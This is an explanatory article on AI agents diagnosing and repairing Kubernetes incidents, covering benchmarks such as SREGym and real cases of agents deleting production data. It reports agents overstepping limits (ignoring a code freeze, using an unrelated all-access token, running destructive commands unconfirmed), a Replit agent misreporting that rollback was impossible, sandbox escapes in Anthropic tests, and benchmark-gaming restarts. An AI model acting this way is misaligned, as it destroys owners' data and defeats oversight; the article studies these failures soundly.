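Recorded incidents can also be easier than real ones because the agent knows that something went wrong, and often when. Bi and colleagues told their agents which period was abnormal and gave them an earlier period for comparison. They also judged 348 of 542 incidents eligible. They rejected incidents with no visible evidence of the fault or with trouble that began before it, but an on-call engineer has to handle those too. Most faults in recorded incidents are also artificial. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*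 (2026), a study that used ITBench, limits its claims to faults injected into one demonstration application.

Snapshots make it possible to compare agents fairly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, point out that the same injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach from one live run to the next, so two agents may face different incidents. They created 754 faults in two demonstration applications, a shop and a train-ticket service, and recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned for each fault. An agent chooses a tool and a target, such as the recent logs of one service, and receives the recorded response. The ticket service has an average of 1,708 recorded responses per incident. Unrecorded queries return an error or an empty result.

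This set-up still measures whether an agent looks in the right places, interprets what it finds correctly and stops at the right point. Much production work takes the same form, including nearly everything the Kiro team's alarm-investigating agent does.

### Correct answers with missing evidence

Wang and colleagues also checked how agents reached their answers. For each incident, they listed the facts needed to establish the cause, allowing for different ways to establish it, and searched the agent's tool results for them. GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault in 68 percent of incidents in each application. But it gave nearly half of those correct answers without having collected all the required facts (33.1 percent of all shop incidents and 29.4 percent of all ticket-service incidents).

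Such a result could mean that the researchers had overlooked a valid way to establish the cause, so they read 100 of these runs from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed while other explanations were still possible. In the other five, it established the cause in a way the researchers had missed. The agents also receive a list of permitted answers, which makes guessing easier than it would be in production.

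Experienced engineers also recognise faults from a single log line, and for some repairs, such as rolling back a service, that is enough. Other repairs require more facts. In Kubernetes, a Service is a stable address that forwards requests to the pods carrying a certain label. In one incident, the shipping Service was set to forward requests to pods labelled `shipping_service`, but no pods had that label. The agent correctly reported a mismatch but never looked up the pods' actual label, `shippingservice`, which an engineer would need to fix the Service. In another incident, a service's response time had risen from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds, and the agent blamed a delay in the program's code. It was right, but it had not opened the code, and a slow network can produce a similar alert.

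The harness affects how thoroughly an agent investigates. With the model GLM-5.1, a simple loop collected the full evidence in 68 percent of the shop incidents. Codex did so in 83 percent, but used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Accuracy rose less, from 81 to 86 percent. The extra work may therefore be worthwhile when a person needs to check the diagnosis, even if it seldom changes the answer.

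Lu and colleagues tested whether agents understood how a fault had spread. They traced the true path for each of 500 incidents and compared it with the links that the agent drew between services. If the agent drew a links, the true path has t, and m of them match, the score is

F1 = 2m / (a + t)

At the tea shop, the trouble spreads from the payment service to the checkout, and from the checkout to the storefront, so t = 2. An agent that draws one link from payment to checkout and another from payment directly to the storefront has a = 2 and m = 1, which gives 2 / 4 = 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a correct faulty service in 90.0 percent of incidents, but in those incidents its links scored only 0.67 on average. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that their models named a correct service in 76.0 percent of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5 percent.

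### How wrong diagnoses arise

Lu and colleagues read all 154 wrong diagnoses that ThinkDepth.ai produced with two models. The table shows the percentage of each model's wrong runs that contained each mistake. Most runs contained several mistakes.

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Confuses the calling service's side of a problem with the called service's | 86.0 | 61.5 |
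| Invents a fault state outside the permitted list | 82.0 | 20.2 |
| Claims that one service affected another without checking the calls between them | 54.0 | 68.3 |
| Blames the most conspicuous anomaly | 42.0 | 32.7 |
| Does not check the resources or restarts of specific components | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Treats silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0 | 44.2 |
| Keeps an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0 | 34.6 |
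| Makes no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0 | 51.9 |

Qwen more often failed to look for evidence, while Claude more often found it and misread it.

An incident that Bi and colleagues followed shows how an unreachable service that logs no errors can mislead agents. An inventory Service matched no pods, so every connection to it failed. The inventory program logged no errors because no requests reached it, and its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. The shopping cart, which depends on it, produced many errors. Two agents with partly fixed procedures blamed the cart. One had a procedure with no step for reading logs. The other examined only the calls that each service received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving them. Agents that ran on the same model but chose their own queries found "connection refused" messages in the cart's log and traced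 them to the inventory.

Simple harnesses that left the investigation to the model averaged 65 to 77 percent across all 90 incidents and three mid-priced models, while five published agents with more fixed procedures averaged 16 to 53 percent. The study did not remove the fixed steps from any agent, so it doesn't prove that those steps caused the difference.

An agent can also create its own misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, then treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident.

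Simple reminders can reduce some of these mistakes. Lu and colleagues gave agents an overview of the available data and a list of checks before the investigation, and made them compare their draft answer with the evidence before submitting it. Accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of harness, model and benchmark they tried. On one set of incidents, agents abandoned a source of evidence after a failed or empty query in 4.7 percent of runs, down from 15.1 percent. But they confused the calling service with the called service about as often as before, in 13.6 percent of runs compared with 11.8 percent.

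## Failures in repairing a live system

An agent that repairs a live system acts on its own diagnosis, and each change it makes alters the evidence it reads next. Recorded incidents can't test how an agent handles this, so the *SREGym* benchmark runs real applications on live Kubernetes clusters, breaks them, and lets agents try to repair them. Clark, Su and colleagues published it in May 2026 and revised it in November.

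### How SREGym checks a repair

Each of SREGym's 90 problems starts an application, such as a hotel booking site or a train ticket service, sends it simulated user traffic and introduces one or more faults. Many are ordinary configuration mistakes, such as a wrong port or a missing environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts). Others are in the application's code, the controllers that manage a database, the operating system or the disk.

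Clark and colleagues took 34 of the problems from two earlier live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and the original ITBench. Another 43 apply similar faults to other applications and components. The remaining 13 involve kinds of failure that the earlier benchmarks lacked.

In SREGym, the agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and it can inspect or change the cluster with `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis, then repair the system and submit again, without learning whether the diagnosis was right. A mistake in the diagnosis can therefore carry over into the repair, as it would in production. AIOpsLab, by contrast, split each incident into four separate tasks and scored them independently.

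A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the agent found the right component, three whether it described the right fault, and three whether it got the extent of the problem right. All nine count equally, so the score is

S = (number of "yes" answers) / 9

and an agent needs at least 7/9 to pass. If it finds the right component and the right extent but gets the fault itself entirely wrong, it scores 6/9 and fails. A human expert who labelled 100 diagnoses independently agreed with the grader on 95. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90. Two other models agreed with the expert on 85 and 88, so the diagnosis rates depend somewhat on the choice of grader.

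Each problem has its own checks for grading the repair. They test whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy again, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed.

### What the agents diagnosed and repaired

Clark and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, along with Stratus, a research agent designed for reliability work. Each agent ran three times on every problem, for a total of 270 runs. The table shows the number of runs with each outcome, calculated from the published percentages.

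| Agent and model | Diagnosed and repaired | Repaired only | Diagnosed only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 164 | 40 | 32 | 34 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 148 | 64 | 18 | 40 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 144 | 28 | 45 | 53 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 74 | 35 | 35 | 126 |

The end-to-end success rate, shown in the first column, ranged from 27.4 percent for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 to 60.7 percent for Claude Code. Codex diagnosed 189 incidents correctly but failed to repair 45 of them, nearly a quarter.

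The "repaired only" column holds the runs in which an agent fixed a system after misdiagnosing it. Claude Code diagnosed 72.6 percent of incidents correctly and repaired 83.6 percent of those:

0.726 × 0.836 = 0.607

It misdiagnosed the other 27.4 percent and still repaired 54.1 percent of them:

0.274 × 0.541 = 0.148

About 20 percent of Claude Code's repairs (0.148 / 0.755) followed a wrong diagnosis. The share was 16 percent for Codex, 30 percent for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 32 percent for Stratus with Kimi K2.5.

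### When a wrong diagnosis does no harm

Some of these diagnoses were probably close to right, since an agent can fail with six "yes" answers out of nine. Agents also formed new hypotheses when a fix didn't work, so by the end an agent may have understood the fault even though the diagnosis it submitted was wrong. In other runs, Clark and colleagues saw agents recognize a familiar symptom and apply a familiar remedy, which worked even though the agents had not understood the cause.

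A remedy of that kind does no immediate harm if it removes the fault anyway. Suppose the tea shop's agent blames the wrong change in the two o'clock release and rolls the release back. The rollback also removes the unlimited cache, so customers can pay again. But the incident report still blames the wrong change, and a developer who trusts it will correct the wrong code and release the unlimited cache again.

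A plausible repair can leave the fault in place. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of faults that the SREGym team maintains. A social network's web server kept running out of memory because its pods had only 16 MiB each, although the configuration allowed 256 MiB. The limit was being cut by an admission webhook, a program that Kubernetes consults before it creates a pod and that may alter the pod's settings. If an agent restarts the pods, the new ones also get 16 MiB, and if it raises the limit in the configuration, the webhook will probably cut that too. The agent also has to work out which webhook is responsible, since the cluster had four other webhook configurations.

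All 40 repairs that Claude Code made after a wrong diagnosis passed a check for the fault itself, so most of them were probably harmless. An on-call engineer rarely has such a check, because knowing exactly what to test for would mean already having the diagnosis.

### How restarts passed as repairs

Earlier benchmarks had weaker checks. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that restarts pods, with no language model and no information about the incident, could pass 8 of the 18 repair tasks in the original ITBench. It could pass because a restart often relieves the symptoms for a while, which clears the alert without fixing the underlying fault.

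AIOpsLab and ITBench also ran their fault injectors as pods that an agent could recognise and switch off. In 6 of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios, the injector is Chaos Mesh, which produces symptoms such as dropped network traffic, and an agent can end them only by stopping Chaos Mesh. An agent that does so learns about the benchmark rather than how to repair a service. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent and plants actual defects that the agent has to correct.

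Restarts are common even among agents that repair systems properly. Claude Code and Codex made 29 to 40 percent of their changes with `kubectl rollout`, mainly to restart components. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so a restart is often the last step of a real repair. To tell such a restart from one used in place of a repair, a supervisor has to check what the agent changed beforehand. If the agent changed nothing, the fault is probably still there.

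### Stopping at the first anomaly

Most of the wrong diagnoses that Clark and colleagues describe began when the agent found something odd, took it for the cause and stopped looking. In one problem, the frontend of an online shop lacked an environment variable that it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any of their runs on this problem. Stratus settled on a different component with a low memory limit, and Claude Code settled on the system that stores traces. Stratus then raised the memory limit, which did not fix the frontend.

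Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but dismissed it. In another problem, the researchers set an invalid password on a database, and a service that depended on it crashed because it could not log in. The agents often blamed a memory shortage because the containers had low memory limits. But they had also seen a basic network connection to the database succeed while the service's own connection failed, which is consistent with a password problem but not a memory shortage. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still chose memory.

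Lu and colleagues found a similar habit in recorded incidents. The habit does more harm on a live system, because the agent uses its repair attempts on the wrong component and may leave unnecessary changes behind.

To see how easily agents are distracted, Clark and colleagues repeated every run with noise, which consisted of small disturbances unrelated to the fault that clear up by themselves, such as a pod crashing and coming back or a few requests going missing. Every five minutes, the benchmark picked two disturbances at random and ran them for two minutes. The share of correct diagnoses fell by 10 to 11 percentage points for Claude Code, Codex and Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 2 points for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, which had the fewest correct diagnoses without noise. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the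 disturbance the agent was pursuing.

Repair rates were more stable, moving by less than 2 points in either direction for three of the four combinations. When a failure persists after the agent has dealt with a passing disturbance, the agent can see that it was wrong. It never gets that feedback on a written diagnosis.

### Undoing a failed repair

Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. Without noise it had the highest repair rate, 78.5 percent, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo-and-retry. When a repair doesn't work, Stratus reverses its changes before it tries another. Without the undo step, three wrong guesses could leave the cluster with a raised memory limit, a changed port and a missing rule, and the fourth attempt would start with more faults than the first.

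Retries seem to have helped Stratus repair incidents it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one, and repaired 61.5 percent of the misdiagnosed incidents, the best rate of any combination. Claude Code, using the same model without the retry mechanism, repaired 54.1 percent. The two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

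With noise, Stratus's repair rate fell to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76 percent. Stratus often ran out of time in these runs, and it averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis. How well undo-and-retry works also depends on the model. With Kimi K2.5, Stratus made 1.90 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, hardly more than after a correct one, and repaired only 21.7 percent of those incidents. Undo-and-retry helps an agent that notices its repair has failed and has time for another, but it can't help after an irreversible change, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

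### An overload that sustains itself

The tea shop's checkout retried its requests when the payment service was slow, which made the service even slower. Such a loop can keep running after its original cause is gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and SREGym recreates one in a hotel booking application.

The services in that application call one another over the network. The researchers set each caller to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times, then sent the application 3,000 requests per second. As long as the services respond within 50 milliseconds, nobody notices anything. The benchmark then briefly overloads the processors. Responses take longer than 50 milliseconds, and the callers start to retry. If every attempt times out, each request turns into 1 + 30 = 31 attempts, and the services face up to

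3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts per second.

The processors are soon free again, but the retries keep the services too busy to respond within 50 milliseconds, so the callers continue retrying. An engineer who arrives ten minutes later finds the system still overloaded, although the event that started the overload is over.

Each of SREGym's metastable problems combines two faults: an application setting that multiplies the work, such as the retry policy, and a limit on processor time or memory that leaves the system without spare capacity. The limit causes no error messages or failed traces, so an agent can find it only by checking the configuration. Agents reliably found the faulty setting, but no agent identified both faults in any run. Codex found the limit once, but dismissed the setting as a side effect.

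Some agents still restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs. The restart, which cleared the backlog of retries, was a necessary part of the repair. But these agents had almost never noticed the limit, so in most cases they probably left it in place, and the system would have little capacity to absorb the next surge.

Other agents misidentified the kind of fault. In one problem, a setting called GOGC made programs clear unused memory far too often, in a cluster with little spare capacity. One agent noticed that the frontend waited about 300 milliseconds for a reply to a request that the other service handled in microseconds. It concluded that someone had added about 150 milliseconds of network delay in each direction, and it proposed removing a network rule that did not exist. It never checked GOGC or restarted the programs.

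### Disk errors blamed on the application

In another SREGym problem, one machine's disk intermittently returns errors when a program reads a file. The databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each ran on this problem three times without noise. None of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22, or two "yes" answers out of nine, and all scored zero on the questions about what the fault was.

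The disk was failing, but the agents blamed a cache for dropping its connections, heavy traffic for overwhelming the cache, or the application for handling the read error badly. The application shouldn't crash on a read error, but fixing that would still leave a failing disk in the machine. An engineer who sees this message would normally check the kernel log and the disk's own health report, and none of the agents suggested either check.

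The agents' choice of tools may explain part of this. Between 60 and 72 percent of their tool calls were `kubectl` commands that only read data, and about 87 percent of those either displayed the state of Kubernetes objects or printed a container's log. These commands show what Kubernetes and the application record about themselves, so a bad disk appears only through the error messages of other software.

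### How few runs lie behind the hardest problems

The disk problem and the metastable problems are among the 13 new ones. In runs without noise, each agent succeeded end to end on these 13 less than 30 percent of the time. Claude Code succeeded in 28.2 percent of runs, compared with 60.8 percent on the problems taken from earlier benchmarks. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 17.9 percent, compared with 63.7 percent on the earlier problems, and Codex in 15.4 percent, compared with 57.8 percent.

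With noise, however, Claude Code's result on the new problems rose from 28.2 to 48.7 percent. The small number of runs probably explains the rise, since it would be strange for random disturbances to help an agent find faults, and they made Claude Code worse on the other 77 problems. Thirteen problems with three runs each make 39 runs, so the result rose from 11 successes to 19. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, and the observed difference of 20.5 points would be a little under two standard errors. But three runs on the same problem tend to end the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger. The rise is only eight successes, and three problems that went from failure to success in every run would add nine.

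Noise hardly changed the number of successful repairs Claude Code made, which was 29 without noise and 30 with it. On familiar problems, a successful repair is decent evidence that Claude Code has found the cause, but on these problems, 18 of the 29 successful repairs without noise followed a wrong diagnosis.

The same caution applies to any ranking of the agents on the new problems, but it barely applies to the gap between new and familiar problems, which is large and appears for every agent. SREGym may also make agents look more capable than they are. Its largest application has 40 services, while large companies run thousands, and its noise leaves out many disturbances that occur in production, such as a resource that slowly runs out.

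### What newer models do

The models in these tests date from early 2026, and stronger ones have replaced them. Most of the later results are for SREGym-Lite, which had 17 faults in October 2026. Rachleff and colleagues at Cognition collected the best published end-to-end score for each model.

| Model | Agent | Success (%) | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1 | SREGym leaderboard |
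| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5 | SREGym leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5 | SREGym leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3 | Cognition |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1 | Cognition |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100 | Cognition |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100 | Cognition |

Cognition sells Devin Oncall and ran those tests itself. The leaderboard also lists 100 percent for CloudThinker with GPT-6 Astra, so Cognition's tests aren't the only evidence that an agent can reach the top score. The best agents can now diagnose and repair every fault in the set, so their SREGym-Lite scores no longer show which is better.

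These scores aren't comparable with the 60.7 percent from the full benchmark, because the faults are different and many in the smaller set may be easier to find. Su and colleagues, who work on SREGym, diagnosed 80 of 105 incidents from an earlier 21-fault version without using an agent. An ordinary program collected the state of the cluster and summarised it by component. Jev, a model that only picks from a list of supplied answers, then chose the likely source and the best evidence for it. The median diagnosis took 14.6 seconds. The pipeline diagnosed 16 of the faults correctly in all five attempts and the other five in none. It made no repairs, and the researchers may have written the collecting program with these kinds of fault in mind. Even so, faults that a fixed procedure can find in 15 seconds are a weak test of an agent that can investigate for half an hour.

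Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used SREGym to test Scout 1.0, a model it trained to investigate incidents. Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* that the company found the model's "high" setting competitive with the leading models at half their cost or less, and at a tenth of the cost of Astra and Fable. Cheaper investigations make it practical to run an agent on every alert, but the lower cost is little evidence that Scout can handle a metastable failure or a bad disk.

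Rachleff and colleagues write that newer agents still stop at the first plausible cause in real production systems, and that an engineer has to tell them to investigate further. To address this, Cognition has a second agent read the first one's reasoning and results during the investigation. The second agent checks whether the first has mistaken correlation for cause, dismissed contradictory data, or mistaken a trigger for the underlying problem. Clark and colleagues saw all three errors in much weaker models.

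Faults in production systems also seldom occur one at a time. *SRE-Marathon*, from September 2026, puts an agent in charge of a Kubernetes system for a long stretch, with new faults arriving before the old ones are gone. The benchmark runs the agent at fixed intervals and gives it the alerts so far and a workspace for notes. For each fault, the agent earns credit for linking the related alerts, then for locating the fault, then for repairing it. Agents often managed the first two steps but almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active.

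## Destructive actions in production

One wrong command on a production system can delete data that a business depends on, whereas a failed repair on a benchmark cluster does no lasting harm because the researchers discard the cluster afterwards. The owners of three production systems have published accounts of an agent deleting their data when nobody had asked it to.

### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

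Replit is an online service where people describe an app in words and an agent builds and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days. According to SaaStr, he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

Some database queries then came back empty. The agent responded by running commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It could do this because Replit used a single database for development and live data, although Lemkin had assumed there were two. The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit enforced it.

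When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent falsely answered that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

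SaaStr calls the answer a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. An agent that didn't know about the rollback could have given the same answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, and gave the agent access to the documentation. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

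### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club

Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev also ran the DataTalks.Club course platform there, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Claude advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev put them in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

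Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what followed:

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and began to create all of it again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but some duplicates already existed.
3. Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool, and to delete only those.
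4. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the deletion with the AWS tool. It announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.
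6. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run.

The agent's reasoning would have been sound with the first state file, which recorded only what Terraform had just created. But the old file recorded the production platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and automatic database snapshots.

Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after Grigorev had corrected it, and the agent could destroy production only because the missing file was now in place.

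To get a quick response from AWS, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to the monthly bill. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in the console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared storage, has turned on deletion protection, and rebuilds the database from its backup every night to check that the backup works. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands.

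### Cursor and PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was running an agent in Cursor, a code editor, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. Reports give different dates for the accident, but the founder says it happened on Friday 24 April.

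Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage on which a database keeps its files. The volume was at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The agent searched for an API token, a string that authorises requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation on the account. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds. The request also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

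When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

Railway recovered the data. Its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the company keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disaster. The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

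Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells that customer that the 48-hour window did not cover deletions through the API. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the window now covers them too.

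### How far the accidents share a sequence

The PocketOS accident suggests a sequence in which an agent meets an obstacle and guesses which systems a command will affect. The agent has more access than its task requires, and it runs the command, which is irreversible, without a confirmation step. The other two accidents only partly follow this sequence.

| Step | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
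|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Empty query results | Could not finish the clean-up with the AWS tool | Mismatched credentials |
| Wrong guess about scope | By the owner; the agent's is unknown | That "destroy" would remove only duplicates | That the deletion would affect only staging |
| Access broader than the task | Yes, one database for development and live data | Partly, since the task involved shared infrastructure | Yes, a token for the whole account |
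| Irreversible command | No, a rollback worked | Not for AWS, which restored a snapshot | Not for Railway, which recovered the data |
| No confirmation | Yes, and against written instructions | No, the owner knew of the command and let it run | Yes |

All the deletions turned out to be reversible, but Grigorev and Crane could not have restored their recent data themselves. Each depended on a copy that the provider held and the customer could not see. A customer who has not asked the provider about such copies beforehand is relying on luck.

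The DataTalks.Club incident fits the pattern least well on confirmation, because there was a human check of a kind. Grigorev read the agent's announcement and could have stopped it, but the announcement included only the command, not the resources it would destroy. Terraform normally lists those resources and waits for someone to type "yes", and a database on that list would have been hard to miss. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the wait.

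People also guess wrongly about scope. Lemkin thought that the app had two databases, and until the course platform went offline, Grigorev thought that the clean-up was removing duplicates. The agents, though, acted faster and were more willing to delete things to get around an obstacle.

A fourth case shows the same readiness, though the evidence is limited. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a short post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. The post doesn't contain enough detail to tell whether the review failed or the user approved the change without understanding it.

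### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane published the reply as a written confession. The reply is the only direct source for the claim that the agent expected the deletion to affect only staging.

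The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes its answer from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion, the safety rules and a question that implied a serious mistake. The model keeps no log of the computation that produced the deletion request, so it can't look up the reason. A different model that had deleted nothing could write much the same confession from the same transcript.

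The details of the confession support this view. The agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands as one it had broken, but deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover what it had done. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent also explained itself afterwards, saying it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, scoring the damage at 95 out of 100. SaaStr repeats "panicked" in its account of the cause, although the word comes from the same agent that was wrong about the rollback.

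Agents often write down a reason before they call a tool, and that text is part of the model's input when it generates the call. One commenter in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that asking an agent why it did something misunderstands how it works, because an agent only produces text and does not decide before acting. Claude wrote its announcement to Grigorev before acting, so the announcement is better evidence of its reasons than either confession. The announcement as Grigorev quotes it is still incomplete, because it omits the most important fact, that the state file had been replaced.

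Engineers can check some parts of an agent's confession against the record of its actions. The PocketOS trajectory should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environments used the volume, but no record can confirm that it "guessed". An incident report should therefore be based on the tool calls and their results, and use the agent's later explanation only to decide what to look for.

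### How often agents reach outside their task

A failure rate can't be calculated from accidents alone, because nobody counts the times an agent guessed and was right. Anthropic has measured one step of the sequence. It placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine an agent) and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 percent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

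If the lower rate held for a company's ordinary work, an agent would go outside its limits about 31 times in 1,000 tasks. The true figure is probably much lower, because few ordinary tasks give an agent such an opportunity. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The rate also covers only one kind of accident, in which an agent goes outside its limits, whether or not anything breaks. The PocketOS agent, which took a token from an unrelated file, did roughly what the test measures. The agents at SaaStr and DataTalks.Club used access they already had, so a model could score zero on this test and still delete a production database in the same way.

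### Who was to blame

Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive tool calls, yet the agent's request went through. Crane also cites an earlier case from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should keep the agent read-only. Crane argues more broadly that rules in a prompt are only advice to the model, so the systems that carry out its requests have to enforce them. The Replit case supports this, since the agent ignored eleven warnings.

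Railway accepts much of the criticism. Abdelwahab concedes that the API had no undo and that the page for creating tokens did not make clear what a token could access. But Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that customers cannot limit a token, because Railway offers tokens restricted to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project.

Crane was wrong about that, though a narrower token might not have saved the database. Someone who manages a company's public web domains probably needs access to production. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but nothing in the description suggests that they are limited to particular actions there. A production token made for changing domains could still have been used to delete a production volume.

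Others blame the owners. In another thread on Railway's forum, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user replies that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token if Railway had said what the token could do. In the DataTalks.Club case, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* cites improper supervision, and Grigorev agrees, calling the incident "my fault". That seems a little generous to the agent, which replaced a state file without drawing attention to it and then ran a command that depended on that file.

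The model's contribution to the accident is harder to determine. Abdelwahab stresses that nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and that agents often have a wrong idea of what depends on a system. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Crane's account agrees on the facts. Anthropic's test results also suggest that this behaviour depends on the model, since its rate fell more than twelvefold from one model to its successor. The accident would not have happened if the model had stopped to ask about the mismatched credentials.

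Several other things would also have prevented the loss, including a block in Cursor, an undo in the API, or a token that could only change domains. Each party can truthfully name something that another could have done, so it is more useful to compare how much each remedy would prevent. If Crane deletes a stray token, that protects only PocketOS. Railway's 48-hour window protects all of Railway's customers, whether the mistake comes from an agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer. It doesn't help customers of other providers, while a more careful model would help wherever people use it.

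### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about a service interruption in December 2025. The newspaper, citing unnamed people, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to track their AWS costs. According to WIXX's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

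Amazon calls the interruption brief and attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that granted too much access. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. It calls the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident entirely false. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

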